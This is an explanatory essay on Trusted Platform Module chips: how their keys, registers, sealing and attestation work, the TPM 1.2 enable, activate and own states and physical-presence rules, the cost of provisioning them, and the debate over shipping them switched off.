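# Trusted Platform Modules installed but unused, and what counts as deploying a hardware security feature

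## What a TPM does, and the stages between buying one and relying on it

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip on a computer's motherboard. It holds cryptographic keys and records the software that the computer loaded at startup. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the specification. Chip makers such as Infineon, Broadcom and STMicroelectronics built TPMs to it, and Dell, HP, Lenovo and other manufacturers put them in business PCs from the early 2000s. Many owners got nothing from the chip because it usually came switched off and little of their software had any use for it.

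In April 2002, IBM announced its ThinkPad T30 notebook and described the security chip in select models as the first to conform to version 1.1 of the TPM standard (IBM, 2002). The TCG published version 1.2 in 2003. Arthur and Challener (2015) report in *History of the TPM* that by 2005 it was hard to find a commercial PC without a TPM, and that from that year most PCs with Intel-compatible processors had version 1.2. Version 2.0, a redesign, followed in 2013.

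On Dell's E-Family business laptops from around 2008, the TPM was turned off by default. Dell's guide for technicians who reinstall software on these laptops lists the default setting as "Disabled" and describes a chip in that setting as "non-functional and invisible to the Operating System". To use the chip, a buyer had to open the BIOS setup program (a menu in the PC's firmware, which runs before Windows starts), choose Enabled on the TPM page under Security, and then change another setting from Deactivate to Activate. If the buyer never opened that menu, the laptop had a working TPM that was never used.

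### What the chip could have done

Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace the design to the malware of the late 1990s. Challener worked on the first TPM chip at IBM, so theirs is a designer's account. The usual defence at the time was antivirus software, but malware that gained the same privileges could turn it off. Malware writers had also begun to attack the firmware and the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), which antivirus software rarely examined. The TCG therefore wanted a place outside the computer's main memory to record what software was running. It also wanted every PC maker to be able to afford one, so it aimed to add no more than a dollar to the cost of each machine.

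That price favoured a very simple chip. A TPM is passive and acts only in response to commands from software, so one that no program uses protects nothing. *Trust and Trusted Computing Platforms* (Fisher, McCune and Andrews, 2011), a study from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, points out that because the device is passive, every use of it requires software.

What programs can call on is a pair of built-in keys and a set of special registers.

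The *endorsement key* identifies the chip. It is a pair of linked numbers. Anyone can use the public half to encrypt a message to the chip, and the private half, which stays inside the chip, decrypts it. In its *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) expects the chip's manufacturer to generate the pair and sign a certificate containing the public half, the manufacturer's name and the chip's model. Anyone who trusts that signature can then be confident that a device able to decrypt messages encrypted with the public half is a genuine TPM. Because the key is unique and permanent, someone could also use it to track people. The TCG therefore restricted it to decryption, and only when someone becomes the chip's owner or when the chip obtains the separate signing keys it uses for reports.

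The *storage root key* protects other keys. The chip creates it when a person or an organisation takes ownership by setting an owner password. A one-dollar chip has little memory, so it keeps most keys outside itself, in encrypted form. In the procedure Osborn and Challener describe, software requests a new key and the TPM generates one. The TPM bundles the key with the password information and a secret value that only this chip holds, encrypts the bundle under the storage root key and returns it to the software, which saves it on the hard disk. To use the key later, the software sends the bundle back, and the TPM decrypts it, compares the secret value with its own and checks the password. A thief who copies the disk cannot open the bundles without that chip. If a new owner takes over and the chip makes a new storage root key, anything encrypted under the old one can no longer be decrypted.

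The *platform configuration registers* (PCRs) hold the record of what the computer started with. The TCG specified at least sixteen of them. Software cannot write a value into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. In TPM 1.2 the rule is

new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ hash of the next item)

where SHA-1 is the hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two numbers end to end. When the PC starts, the firmware hashes the bootloader, extends a PCR with the result and only then runs the bootloader, which does the same to the next program. If the register starts at 0 and the computer loads a bootloader with hash *b* and a kernel with hash *k*, the register ends at SHA-1(SHA-1(0 ‖ *b*) ‖ *k*). A tampered bootloader changes *b* and with it the final value. Malware that runs afterwards can extend the register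 again, but it has no practical way to work out an extension that would bring back the value a clean machine would show. Nothing measures the very first piece of code, so the manufacturer has to write-protect it; an attacker who replaced it could feed the chip the expected hashes.

The registers record events but do not block them, so a computer with a tampered bootloader still starts. The Trusted Computing Group intended a machine to be able to enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it cannot misreport that state. Something other than the registers has to act on the record. In disk encryption this is the TPM itself, and in network access it is another computer.

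### Unlocking a disk

BitLocker, the disk-encryption program in Microsoft Windows, encrypts the disk with one key and protects that key with another, the volume master key. The disk's security therefore depends on keeping the master key safe. Pirker and Haas (2024) explain in *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support* that BitLocker can protect the master key with a TPM key *sealed* to the correct boot state. Sealing means encrypting something together with a set of PCR values, so that the chip will decrypt it only when its PCRs hold those values again.

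When the laptop starts normally, the registers fill with the expected values, the TPM releases the key and Windows loads. If a thief moves the disk to another computer, that computer's TPM cannot open the bundle. If malware has replaced the bootloader, the registers hold the wrong values, so the laptop's own TPM does not release the key and the disk stays locked until someone types in a separate recovery key.

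Sealing without a PIN protects well against altered software and against a thief who takes only the disk, but less well against a thief who has the whole laptop and can solder to its motherboard. Pirker and Haas cite a 2019 demonstration in which an attacker soldered a programmable chip to the wires between a TPM and the motherboard of a Microsoft Surface tablet and read the master key as it passed. BitLocker can also require a PIN at startup, which defeats this attack. According to Arthur and Challener, immunity to physical attack was a specific non-goal for the TCG, which left it to manufacturers as a way to compete.

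### Admitting a laptop to a network

In the network example, an employee's laptop requests access to a company's internal network. The company wants to admit only its own machines, and only if nobody has altered their software. An ordinary network might identify the laptop by its MAC address, the hardware number of its network card, but Fisher and colleagues note that malicious software can easily fake this address.

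A TPM offers *attestation*, a signed report about the machine's state. Osborn and Challener set out the exchange:

1. The company's server sends the laptop a nonce, a random number that it will never use again.
2. Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM and requests a "quote".
3. The TPM hashes its PCR values together with the nonce and signs the result with an identity key, which it uses only for this purpose.
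4. The laptop returns the quote, and the server verifies the signature and decides whether to grant access.

The nonce stops an attacker from recording a good report and replaying it later. The server, or whoever else receives an attestation, is the *verifier*. A PCR value is only a number, so in the TCG's fuller version of the protocol the laptop also sends a log of everything it measured, along with certificates that authenticate the chip. The verifier recomputes the register from the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is genuine and shows which programs ran.

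The verifier's work is difficult. Fisher and colleagues observe that a report shows which code a machine loaded but not whether that code is secure. Any software update also changes the hashes, so they call these chains of measurement brittle. A company that wants to refuse altered laptops therefore needs a current list of good values and a rule for laptops that fail the check after a firmware update. The Trusted Computing Group expected hardware and software manufacturers to supply reference values for their products. The scheme depended on many firms doing so, which the TPM could not ensure.

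### Five stages

Both examples use the same chip, but they require different amounts of work from people. It helps to separate five stages between buying a TPM and relying on it.

| Stage | What is true | On the 2008 laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | The TPM is in the machine | True on delivery |
| Switched on | The firmware starts the chip and the operating system can send it commands | Someone changes the settings in the firmware menu |
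| Provisioned | The chip has the owner, keys and certificates that a given task needs | Someone takes ownership; the chip creates its storage root key |
| Used | Software depends on the chip for a real task | BitLocker seals a key to the boot state |
| Checked | Someone acts on what the chip reports | The company's server turns away a laptop whose report is wrong |

The specification for TPM 1.2 has formal states of its own, but they cover only the early part of this sequence.

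Disk encryption can use the TPM without any outside party having to read anything, because the TPM itself compares the registers with the sealed values. One person with one laptop therefore gets the whole benefit. However, Fisher and colleagues mention that BitLocker treats the TPM as optional, so a count of encrypted disks may include machines whose TPMs are unused.

Using TPMs to control network access requires checking the signed reports they produce, called quotes. Suppose every laptop in a company sends a valid quote each morning, and the server stores the quotes and admits every laptop. The TPMs are enabled, provisioned and in use, but the network is as open as it was before. A TPM signs a tampered laptop's report just as it signs a clean laptop's, so the company gains something only when the server refuses a machine or at least alerts someone who inspects it.

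Sealing and attestation also need different provisioning. For sealing, an owner and a storage root key are enough. For attestation, the chip also needs an identity key, and the verifier needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to a real TPM. The TCG originally planned for an outside service, a privacy certificate authority, to vouch for the identity key without disclosing the endorsement key behind it. Arthur and Challener report that privacy groups complained about the lack of such services. They also report that PC makers shipped the endorsement key's certificate on the hard disk, and that corporate IT departments often deleted it when they wiped the disk on arrival to install their own software. The TCG responded by adding about two kilobytes of permanent memory to the chip in version 1.2. Before that change, a company's TPMs could have been ready for disk encryption but not for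 attestation, with no outward sign of the difference.

As a middle case, a company can use a TPM key only to prove which laptop is connecting, without checking its software. The server still has to check a signature, but it needs no list of good software values, and the company can revoke a stolen laptop's key. Fisher and colleagues judged in January 2011 that data protection and this kind of device identity were ready to deploy. They considered measuring software all the way up from startup less ready because, apart from limited deployment in BitLocker, it existed as an open-source prototype and lacked full industry support.

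A single chip can therefore have several deployment dates. If deployment means presence in nearly every new commercial PC, the TPM took about three years from the ThinkPad T30. If it means general use of verifiers that act on reports about a machine's software, the judgement of Fisher and colleagues suggests that nearly nine years was not enough. A forecaster who wants a precedent for a new safeguard, in AI chips for instance, could cite the TPM for either figure, so a claim about how long a hardware safeguard took to deploy is unclear unless it names the stage.

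## Enabled, activated and owned: how a TPM 1.2 was brought into service

Two changes in the firmware menu enabled and activated the TPM in a 2008 Dell laptop, but the chip could not protect a key until it also had an owner. The TPM 1.2 specification treats enabled, activated and owned as separate states, each with its own rule about who may change it. Those rules determined how much work a company had to do before its chips were useful.

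### Eight combinations

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) describes a TPM as enabled or disabled, active or inactive, and owned or unowned.

A *disabled* TPM cannot load keys, seal data or accept an owner. Disabling it erases nothing, so its keys and its owner's secret work again once someone enables it.

Like a disabled TPM, an *inactive* (or *deactivated*) one cannot load keys or seal data. The TCG explains the separate state as a convenience for the operator, the person using the machine, who may want to turn the chip off for a session so that it does not disclose the machine's identity. The command TPM_SetTempDeactivated does this until the next restart.

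An *owned* TPM holds a 160-bit secret, and anyone who can prove they know it counts as the owner. The owner can enable or disable the chip, create the identity keys that sign its reports, and set its policies. Every TPM must leave the factory without an owner.

| Enabled | Active | Owned | What the chip can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything (the specification labels this mode S1) |
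| Yes | Yes | No | Record measurements and accept an owner, even over a network, but not create or load keys (S5) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hold its keys without using them; someone has to activate it and restart the machine |
| Yes | No | No | Accept an owner, on the better reading of the specification, but not use keys until someone activates it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hold its keys without using them; the owner can enable it remotely |
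| No | Yes | No | Nothing with keys, and no new owner until someone at the machine enables it |
| No | No | Yes | Hold its keys; the owner can enable it remotely, but only someone at the machine can activate it |
| No | No | No | Little beyond the commands that change its state (S8) |

The TCG recommended S8 as the default state for delivery. It gave the example of a customer who does not want the chip to report anything or allow remote changes to its settings. From S8, only a person with physical access to the machine can bring the chip into full operation.

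In the same document's second example, which is for companies, the manufacturer ships the laptops in S5. The IT department can then take ownership of each TPM over the company network when the laptop first connects, without sending a technician. The specification therefore allowed this as early as 2003, provided that the buyer arranged it with the manufacturer before delivery.

### Two points the specification leaves unclear

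*Design Principles* contradicts itself on whether a deactivated chip can accept an owner. In discussing activation, it says the major difference between a deactivated chip and a disabled one is that the deactivated chip can take an owner. A page or so later, it requires a chip to be both enabled and active before anyone can install an owner.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011) describes what the chip does on receiving TPM_TakeOwnership. It is part of revision 116, the latest listed on the group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* web page. The chip checks whether it already has an owner, whether a permanent flag allows a new one and whether it has an endorsement key. The list has no check for whether the chip is active. By itself, this is weak evidence that an inactive chip can be given an owner, because the list has no check for a disabled chip either. IBM's *tpm_activate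 Command*, the manual page for a tool that changes the activation state, states directly that an inactive TPM "still allows the tpm_takeownership command to run".

The answer is therefore probably yes, though perhaps not on every chip. Osborn and Challener report that vendors implemented the same TPM 1.2 command in slightly different ways and that some chips could not be corrected after they left the factory.

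*Design Principles* does not explain the exception, but the purpose of activation suggests a reason. Deactivating the chip keeps it from identifying the machine to others, and installing an owner does not by itself send a report to anyone. An IT department could therefore install its owner secret over the network, and the chip would stay unusable until the person at the keyboard activated it.

It is less clear whether a disabled chip still records measurements at startup. *Design Principles* describes S8 as a mode in which everything is off except the commands that change the state. But it also says a disabled chip can still compute SHA-1 hashes, and it leaves the full list of working commands to the volume on data structures.

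A disabled chip probably keeps recording measurements, because its owner can enable it after the operating system has started. If the chip had not recorded measurements during startup, its PCRs would still hold their starting values when it was enabled. Malware could then extend them with the hashes of a clean bootloader and kernel, and the chip would sign a report of a healthy machine.

To prevent a very similar attack, the TCG's 2011 command rules require a chip to shut down if it fails to restore its saved state. Otherwise, untrusted software could reset the registers and imitate the startup code. A disabled chip probably keeps recording, since that would close the same gap. This may have made no practical difference on the Dell laptops, because their "Disabled" setting hid the chip from the operating system, so no software could have read the record.

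### From the factory state to a working key

Suppose a laptop arrives in S8 and its buyer wants a key that the TPM protects. The commands come in this order.

| Step | Command | Who may issue it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enable the chip | TPM_PhysicalEnable | Someone at the machine |
| Activate it | TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated, with the value "false" | Someone at the machine, once the chip is enabled |
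| Restart | TPM_Startup | The PC's startup firmware |
| Allow an owner, if a flag forbids it | TPM_SetOwnerInstall | Someone at the machine |
| Take ownership and create the storage root key | TPM_TakeOwnership | Whoever can send commands to the chip, including over a network |
| Create a key | TPM_CreateWrapKey | Software that knows the secret of the parent key |
| Load the key | TPM_LoadKey2 | Software that knows the secret of the parent key |

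A TPM 1.2 has to be enabled before it can be activated, because TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated does not work on a disabled chip. The Dell menu had its two settings in the same order.

The restart is necessary because the chip keeps two copies of the activation flag. TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated changes the permanent copy, but the chip uses only the temporary copy, which it refreshes from the permanent one at startup. After a technician changes the setting, the chip therefore stays inactive until the laptop restarts.

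TPM_TakeOwnership is the most complex step. The new owner chooses two secrets, one for ownership and one for the storage root key, and encrypts both with the public half of the endorsement key, so that only this chip can read them. The chip decrypts them, generates the storage root key and stores all three. It also generates a new secret value, which it uses to mark its key bundles. Its reply contains the public half of the storage root key and a code computed with the new owner secret. The new owner can use the code to confirm that the right chip received the secret, which makes it possible to take ownership remotely.

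The last two steps, creating a key bundle and loading it back into the chip, are ordinary use. The chip encrypts each new key under a parent key. According to *Intro TPM*, a set of notes on a Virginia Tech course site, the storage root key is always loaded, so it can be the first parent.

If a company forgets the owner secret, the TPM cannot recover it, and the company has to clear the chip. Without the secret, clearing requires someone at the machine and the command TPM_ForceClear. Clearing discards the storage root key, which makes every existing key bundle unusable, and returns the chip's settings to the manufacturer's defaults. The endorsement key survives. If the default was S8, a technician has to start again from the first step.

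### How a chip knows that someone is there

Four of the commands above, counting TPM_ForceClear, require *physical presence*, proof that a person is at the machine. The idea is older than version 1.2. O'Reilly's *Descriptions of TPM Capabilities*, an extract from a book on the earlier Trusted Computing Platform Alliance specification, describes TPM_PhysicalEnable as a command that software cannot subvert.

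The chip cannot detect a person directly, so it represents physical presence as a flag in its temporary memory. The flag can be set through a pin that the manufacturer wires to something a person operates, such as a switch, or by the PC's firmware sending the command TSC_PhysicalPresence. Permanent settings in the chip determine which of the two methods it accepts.

On a PC, firmware can set the flag during the power-on self-test, before any operating system runs. The TCG reasoned that nobody can interfere with the self-test software without physical access to the machine. The firmware then carries out whatever the person has chosen in the setup menu, clears the flag and sets a lock that stops TSC_PhysicalPresence from working until the next restart. Malware that starts later, inside Windows, therefore cannot use the command to fake someone's presence.

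If the firmware does not set the lock, any program with access to the chip could enable it, deactivate it or erase its keys. The TCG left the details to PC makers, and its own guidance was not quite consistent. Its formal rules require a physical mechanism that no software can subvert, but its commentary allows a "heavily guarded" exception through which a remote party can assert physical presence. As a similar safeguard for TPM_ForceClear, the TCG assumed that startup code would turn the command off each time the machine started.

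An employee who is physically present can also use TPM_PhysicalDisable to turn off a chip that the IT department owns, without the owner secret. The keys remain, but the laptop can't use them until someone enables the chip again.

### Queuing a request for the next restart

Only firmware can establish physical presence, so a Windows program cannot enable a TPM by itself. The TCG's Physical Presence Interface lets the operating system leave a request with the firmware through ACPI, the standard an operating system uses to call routines that the PC maker supplies.

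Microsoft's *Trusted Execution Environment ACPI Profile*, written for Windows 8 and TPM 2.0, gives an example in which an administrator clears the chip. Windows passes the request to the firmware and restarts the computer. Early in startup, the firmware finds the request and displays a warning that cryptographic keys will be lost. The person at the machine presses one key to accept or another to reject. If they accept, the firmware clears the chip and starts Windows. Windows can then check whether the request succeeded, was not confirmed, or failed for another reason.

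Requests to enable and activate a TPM 1.2 worked the same way. Users didn't have to find the right page of a firmware menu, and a company could queue the request on all its laptops with a script. Someone still had to press the right key on each laptop during the few seconds when an unfamiliar message appeared before Windows started. If an employee rejected the request, the chip stayed as it was.

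The interface includes settings that waive the confirmation. In Microsoft's profile, NoPPIClear lets Windows clear the chip without asking anyone, but turning this setting on always requires confirmation. Unless the manufacturer has set it at the factory, someone has to be at the machine at least once.

### What it costs to do this by hand

Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops already on employees' desks, all in S8, and a technician needs ten minutes per laptop to restart it, find the menu, change two settings, restart it again and check the result.

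10,000 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 1,670 hours ≈ 208 eight-hour days

This is most of a working year for one person. The ten minutes per laptop is an assumption. At five minutes the total would be 104 days, and at twenty it would be 417. Travel between offices and appointments with the laptops' users would add more time.

Ten minutes of a technician's time, at an assumed $40 an hour, costs about $6.70 per laptop, several times the TCG's one-dollar target for the chip.

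The company could avoid most of this labour with some planning. A technician already installing the company's software on a new laptop might need only two more minutes, which would reduce the total to about 42 days. Delivery in S5 would remove the visit. The labour was therefore greatest for companies that decided to use the TPM after buying their laptops, and it was probably not decisive for a company that wanted the chip from the start.

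A home user had only one machine to set up, but had to know that the chip existed, that it was off, and which menu to open to turn it on.

### One owner was too few

Without an owner, even an enabled and active TPM 1.2 was of little use to the laptop's firmware. Osborn and Challener explain that the firmware could hash code and extend the PCRs but could not create or load keys.

The storage root key does not exist until someone takes ownership, so an unowned chip has no key with which to encrypt a new one. Extending a register needs no key, so it works from the first startup.

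Firmware could have solved this by taking ownership itself, but a TPM 1.2 can have only one owner, and TPM_TakeOwnership fails once an owner secret is set. If a PC maker's firmware had taken ownership, the maker would have had to either shut out the user or share a secret that gives full control over the chip. The TCG decided early on to leave ownership to applications that run after startup, so firmware developers had to write their code for a chip without an owner.

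As a result, firmware on these PCs could record what it loaded but could not securely check the record. For example, it could not seal a secret to a good boot state and test whether the chip would release it at the next startup. Checking was left to the operating system or an application, if the user had installed one that did it.

### Separate hierarchies in TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0 divides the single owner's role among several *hierarchies*, which are families of keys that each have their own root and authorization secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) specifies separate authorizations for the platform, the owner and endorsement. In practice, the PC maker's firmware controls the platform hierarchy, the owner and the operating system control the storage hierarchy, and the endorsement hierarchy contains the keys that identify the chip.

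Firmware can now create keys, encrypt data and check the PCRs before the machine has an operating system, without touching the user's keys. Osborn and Challener describe the firmware and the user as simultaneous owners. The user gives up some control, since the firmware holds a secret that can clear the chip without the owner's consent.

Much of the old procedure disappeared along with the single owner, as Microsoft's profile for Windows 8 shows. The firmware must leave the storage and endorsement hierarchies available when it hands over to the Windows startup program. Once a PC has shipped, its firmware may not offer an option that hides the TPM 2.0 from the operating system, except where the PC maker lets the user switch to TPM 1.2 for older software. Dell's 2008 default, which hid the chip from Windows, would have broken this rule.

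Microsoft also kept the old request numbers of the Physical Presence Interface but made most of them do nothing. When software sends one of these requests, the firmware reports success without carrying out the operation. Of the standard requests, only the one to clear the chip still changes its state.

This let Windows provision the chip itself. On a new PC the TPM is already switched on and its hierarchies are available, so Windows can send the remaining commands without the user opening a menu or confirming anything. In Microsoft's example, an application detects that the chip is not fully provisioned and starts a wizard that prepares it for use.

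Someone at the keyboard is needed again when the TPM has been used before. A TPM 2.0 locks itself after too many wrong guesses at its secrets, and resetting the lock takes another secret. If someone installs a fresh copy of Windows over an old one, the new copy may not have that secret. The wizard then has to clear the TPM, which someone must confirm by pressing a key when the firmware displays its message. Microsoft allows an exception for Connected Standby machines, which stay online in a low-power mode. Their manufacturers may permanently set NoPPIClear, which lets Windows clear the TPM without anyone's confirmation.

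## Why the chips were shipped switched off, and why that changed

The visits and keypresses that a TPM 1.2 required were the result of a policy. In 2003 the Trusted Computing Group recommended that manufacturers ship the chip disabled, inactive and without an owner. In 2005 it published a general rule, *opt-in*, that the chip should stay off until someone chooses to turn it on. The idea also shaped the chip's design. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 2* (2009), the international standard for the TPM, lists "Opt-In" as one of the chip's components.

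The argument for shipping TPMs switched off is that the chip could work against the person who bought the computer, so that person should decide whether it runs. Every TPM has a unique key that can be used to identify its user. The chip can also sign reports about the computer's software, and a company that receives those reports can refuse to deal with anyone whose software it dislikes.

### A key that identifies its user

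Intel had already faced public hostility over the serial number in its Pentium III processor. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher and one of the most prominent critics of trusted computing, described that number in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) as a first step towards building a TPM's functions into the processor. He guessed that the reaction had caused Intel to pause and "seek safety in numbers" by setting up the consortium that became the TCG.

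The TPM's endorsement key could reveal more than a serial number because it comes with a signed certificate. Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* explains that if outside parties use the certificate, it ties the chip to a particular computer and user.

The separate identity keys for signing reports reduced this risk, and version 1.2 added direct anonymous attestation, a protocol that lets a chip prove it is a genuine TPM without revealing which one it is. But few outside services could vouch for identity keys, so anyone who wanted attestation in those years could not be sure of staying anonymous.

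The claim about identity was correct, though the risk was smaller than the phrase "unique key" suggests. Shipping the chips switched off addressed that risk well, because a chip that signs nothing and accepts no owner does not identify anybody.

### Reports that lock out other software

Anderson was more worried about what others would do with the chip's reports. In his example, Disney's server requires a PC to prove that it is running an approved media player. The chip certifies this, and the server sends an encrypted copy of *Snow White*. The chip releases the decryption key only to that player, and only while the machine remains in an approved state, so the owner cannot watch the film in a different player.

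Anderson called digital rights management (DRM) the original motivation for trusted computing, the TCG's name for its whole scheme. DRM is technology that enforces a publisher's terms on a buyer's own machine. Osborn and Challener, two of the TPM's designers, instead trace the chip to the malware of the late 1990s. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004) that a white paper from the TCG's predecessor had cited DRM with approval as a use of the chip, while the TCG insisted that its architecture was not a DRM system. The designers therefore knew about this use and once welcomed it, but this doesn't show that it was their original motivation.

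Anderson expected the main effect to be lock-in, and films were a smaller part of his argument. A law firm in 2003 could move from Microsoft Office to its free rival OpenOffice by installing the software, training its staff and converting its files. But if a thousand clients had sent the firm documents under TPM protection, it would need a signed certificate from each client before it could move those documents to OpenOffice. Most firms would not bother, and Microsoft could raise its prices.

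Schoen argued that lock-in can happen even if nobody wants it. Before a verifier can accept a computer's report, someone has to find out whether that configuration is secure, and for a new platform this might cost millions of dollars. Developers will study the common platforms first. Less common ones will work with fewer services and lose users, which gives developers even less reason to study them.

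He gave the example of Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows computers. Samba's developers worked out Microsoft's protocol themselves, without needing Microsoft or its customers to do anything. If Windows servers had checked the identity of the software connecting to them, Samba could not have connected until Microsoft or the people running the servers approved it.

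Another of his examples, the open-source online game Netrek, already existed and used no special hardware. To prevent cheating, it checked that players were using approved copies of the program. Its developers wanted other people to write compatible versions, but anyone who changed the public source code and compiled it could not join games that made this check until the new version was approved.

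The critics were technically right, since a server that receives a signed report can refuse the sender for any reason. It is less clear how likely such refusals were on an ordinary PC of the time. Like any verifier, a publisher would have struggled to keep a current list of good measurements, and it would have needed them for every kind of PC its customers owned. Schoen himself called most of the feared applications speculative. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, took a similar view in the Tom's Hardware interview *Does Trusted Computing provide security for users or from them?*, saying that the specification "works both ways" and that the outcome would depend on how companies implemented it.

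### Whether a choice was enough

The TCG responded with a set of principles for companies that used its technology. A committee circulated a draft in 2004 and, according to Stanford CIS's *TCG Best Practices* (2005), published version 1.0 in May 2005. A revision followed that December (Bechtold, *New Best Practices Version*, 2006).

In August 2005, Schneier's *Trusted Computing Best Practices* quoted the central passage of the TCG's document. It said that each owner should have "effective choice and control" over the capabilities that belong to them, and that "their participation must be opt-in". Users should also be able to turn the functions off later, within the owner's policy. Another clause called it inappropriate to coerce people into using the TPM. Schneier thought the document was basically good. A comment published by Stanford CIS (2005) praised its balance but predicted that some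 of its solutions would not prevent the problems it raised. The commentator thought it was probably the best that the members could agree on, given how the TCG was organised.

Two years earlier, Anderson had considered the off switch and thought it would be of little use. In his FAQ, he answered the question "can't you just turn it off?" by saying that you can, but the chip will then withhold the keys to your files and your bank account. As he put it, "You may have more freedom, but end up having less choice." He expected people to leave the chip on because everyone they dealt with used it, as with Microsoft Word. He warned that by 2008 the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable.

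Schoen objected to the coercion clause in the 2004 draft, which allowed a company to use its market power to force people to use the TPM where this was "completely appropriate". That seemed to depend on whether the industry saw it as necessary to stay in business. He called the exception "a hole large enough to fit an industry through", since most firms describe their controversial decisions in those terms. EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) had proposed changing the technology to keep its security benefits but leave the PC's owner in charge. The TCG kept its rule that a machine must not be able to misreport its state, even if its owner wants it to.

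The worry about identity is a much clearer reason to make the chips opt-in than the worry about lock-out. If a bank or film studio demands a report from the chip, a customer who refuses has to go without the service.

The default setting could still protect people from lock-out. Suppose that nine in ten customers have their chips off because the machines came that way. A publisher that demanded a TPM report would lose nine-tenths of its sales, so it does not demand one. If nine in ten chips are on, the publisher loses at most a tenth of its sales, and the people who turned their chips off are locked out. A default of "off" therefore protected even owners who had never heard of the TPM, as long as most owners left the setting alone. But chips that were left off could not protect their owners' disks or networks.

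### How PC makers applied the rule

Opt-in allowed more than one setting, and even the 2003 design document allowed delivery either fully off (S8) or ready for an owner (S5). Manufacturers' settings varied more than that. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA), several major vendors shipped the chip turned off, and at best the starting state varied between vendors and even between one vendor's product lines. The NSA did not name the vendors or count the machines. Dell's 2008 business laptops, which hid the chip from Windows, are consistent with the NSA's description.

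The variation made the TPM a poor foundation for commercial software, because a program designed to use a TPM 1.2 might encounter any of these configurations.

| What the program finds | What has to happen before it can use a TPM key |
| --- | --- |
| No chip | Nothing will help if the PC has none; if the firmware is hiding it, the user has to find the right menu |
| A disabled chip | Someone enables it, activates it, restarts the computer and takes ownership |
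| An enabled but inactive chip | Someone activates it and restarts; it may also need an owner |
| A working chip without an owner | The program or an administrator takes ownership |
| A working chip with an owner | The program needs the secret of a key already in use; if nobody knows it, someone has to clear the chip |

The menus differed between manufacturers, so a software company's help desk would have needed separate instructions for each. Many customers had no TPM ready to use, so the company also had to make its product work without one. That version already worked for everyone. If one customer in twenty had a working chip, to take an invented figure, a TPM version would have been extra work for only that 5%.

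### The NSA's case for turning the chips on

The NSA made its criticism in *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, an undated white paper on the Trusted Computing Group's website. The paper describes version 1.20 of the Physical Presence Interface, through which Windows leaves requests for the firmware, as recently approved and dates it to 15 February 2011. It also says that vendors had shipped over 400 million TPMs in eight years. *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (Wilson, 2011) reported the higher number from an NSA conference that September. Both totals are rounded and may come from different counts, but together with the interface's date they place the white paper in 2011, probably between February and September.

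The NSA also used TPMs on its own laptops. Since July 2007 the Department of Defense had required the chip in all its new computers, according to Help Net Security's *Changing the status quo for security*. The NSA therefore had an interest in software companies writing programs for a chip it had already bought.

Its main charge was that opt-in had inadvertently kept hundreds of millions of TPMs out of company systems. It supported this with three claims.

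**Vendors had read "user" too narrowly.** The NSA pointed out that the TCG's guidance includes PC makers and service providers among the technology's possible users, along with administrators and the people who use the PCs. Some makers had taken on responsibility for the integrity of the firmware they shipped. On this reading, a maker that turned on the chip to protect its firmware was a user making its own choice.

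The wording that Schneier quoted fits this poorly. It gives "each owner" the choice over capabilities that belong to them, and a laptop's TPM belongs to whoever bought the laptop. The NSA cited the December revision of the principles and Schneier cited an earlier text, so the wording may have changed. The argument works better for companies, because an IT department owns its laptops and need not ask each employee, but it could already order laptops with the chips switched on.

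Other controls protected privacy. The NSA noted that the TCG had worked with privacy advocates to reduce several risks, and that the chip gives users control over their private information. Given the separate identity keys and anonymous attestation, this is a reasonable answer to the worry about identification. It does not address lock-out, because control over what the chip discloses does not help a customer whom a service will turn away for disclosing nothing. The white paper mentions "user control" as well as privacy but does not discuss that case.

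The NSA wanted vendors to be able to deliver TPMs that did not require someone at the machine to opt in and that gave security software a predictable configuration. The argument that software developers needed predictability is convincing, but they also needed the chips to be enabled. If every manufacturer had shipped the chip disabled, developers would have known what to expect but still had no enabled chip to use.

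Turning on every TPM 1.2 would also have introduced a risk that the white paper does not mention. A chip in S5 accepts the first owner to claim it, so malware could have taken ownership before the user did and then created the identity keys that sign reports. The user could have recovered by clearing the chip, but only after noticing the takeover. Shipping the chips disabled prevented this. To turn the chips on safely, either the manufacturer or Windows had to provision them promptly, or the TCG had to change the ownership rules.

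The NSA had written that the United States, Britain and the European Union shared the same privacy goals and differed somewhat in how they pursued them. But the German Federal Government (2012), in its white paper on trusted computing and secure boot, took the opposite position from the NSA on the default setting. It said manufacturers must deliver devices with trusted computing turned off, and owners who turn it on must be able to turn it off again without harming software that does not depend on it.

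The German government supported the technology for public administration, industry and private users, and called on German companies to join the TCG. Its main concern was control. It held that owners must be able to manage every trusted computing function on their devices, and that handing any of that control to a manufacturer, or to a component of the device itself, required their informed consent. For government machines, it ruled out any arrangement that would force the owner to give up even partial control to outsiders. Privacy controls inside the chip do not meet that demand, because the demand is about who can switch off a government's computers or lock its data.

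### TPM 2.0 and the new default

In 2013, Osborn and Challener gave the fullest account of the change. They wrote that the biggest hindrance to widespread adoption of TPM 1.2 was "without question" that vendors shipped it turned off. They described this as an early response to an outcry in the computer security community, and cited Anderson's FAQ for the view that the TPM served DRM. Most users never change their firmware settings, so most TPMs had never been turned on.

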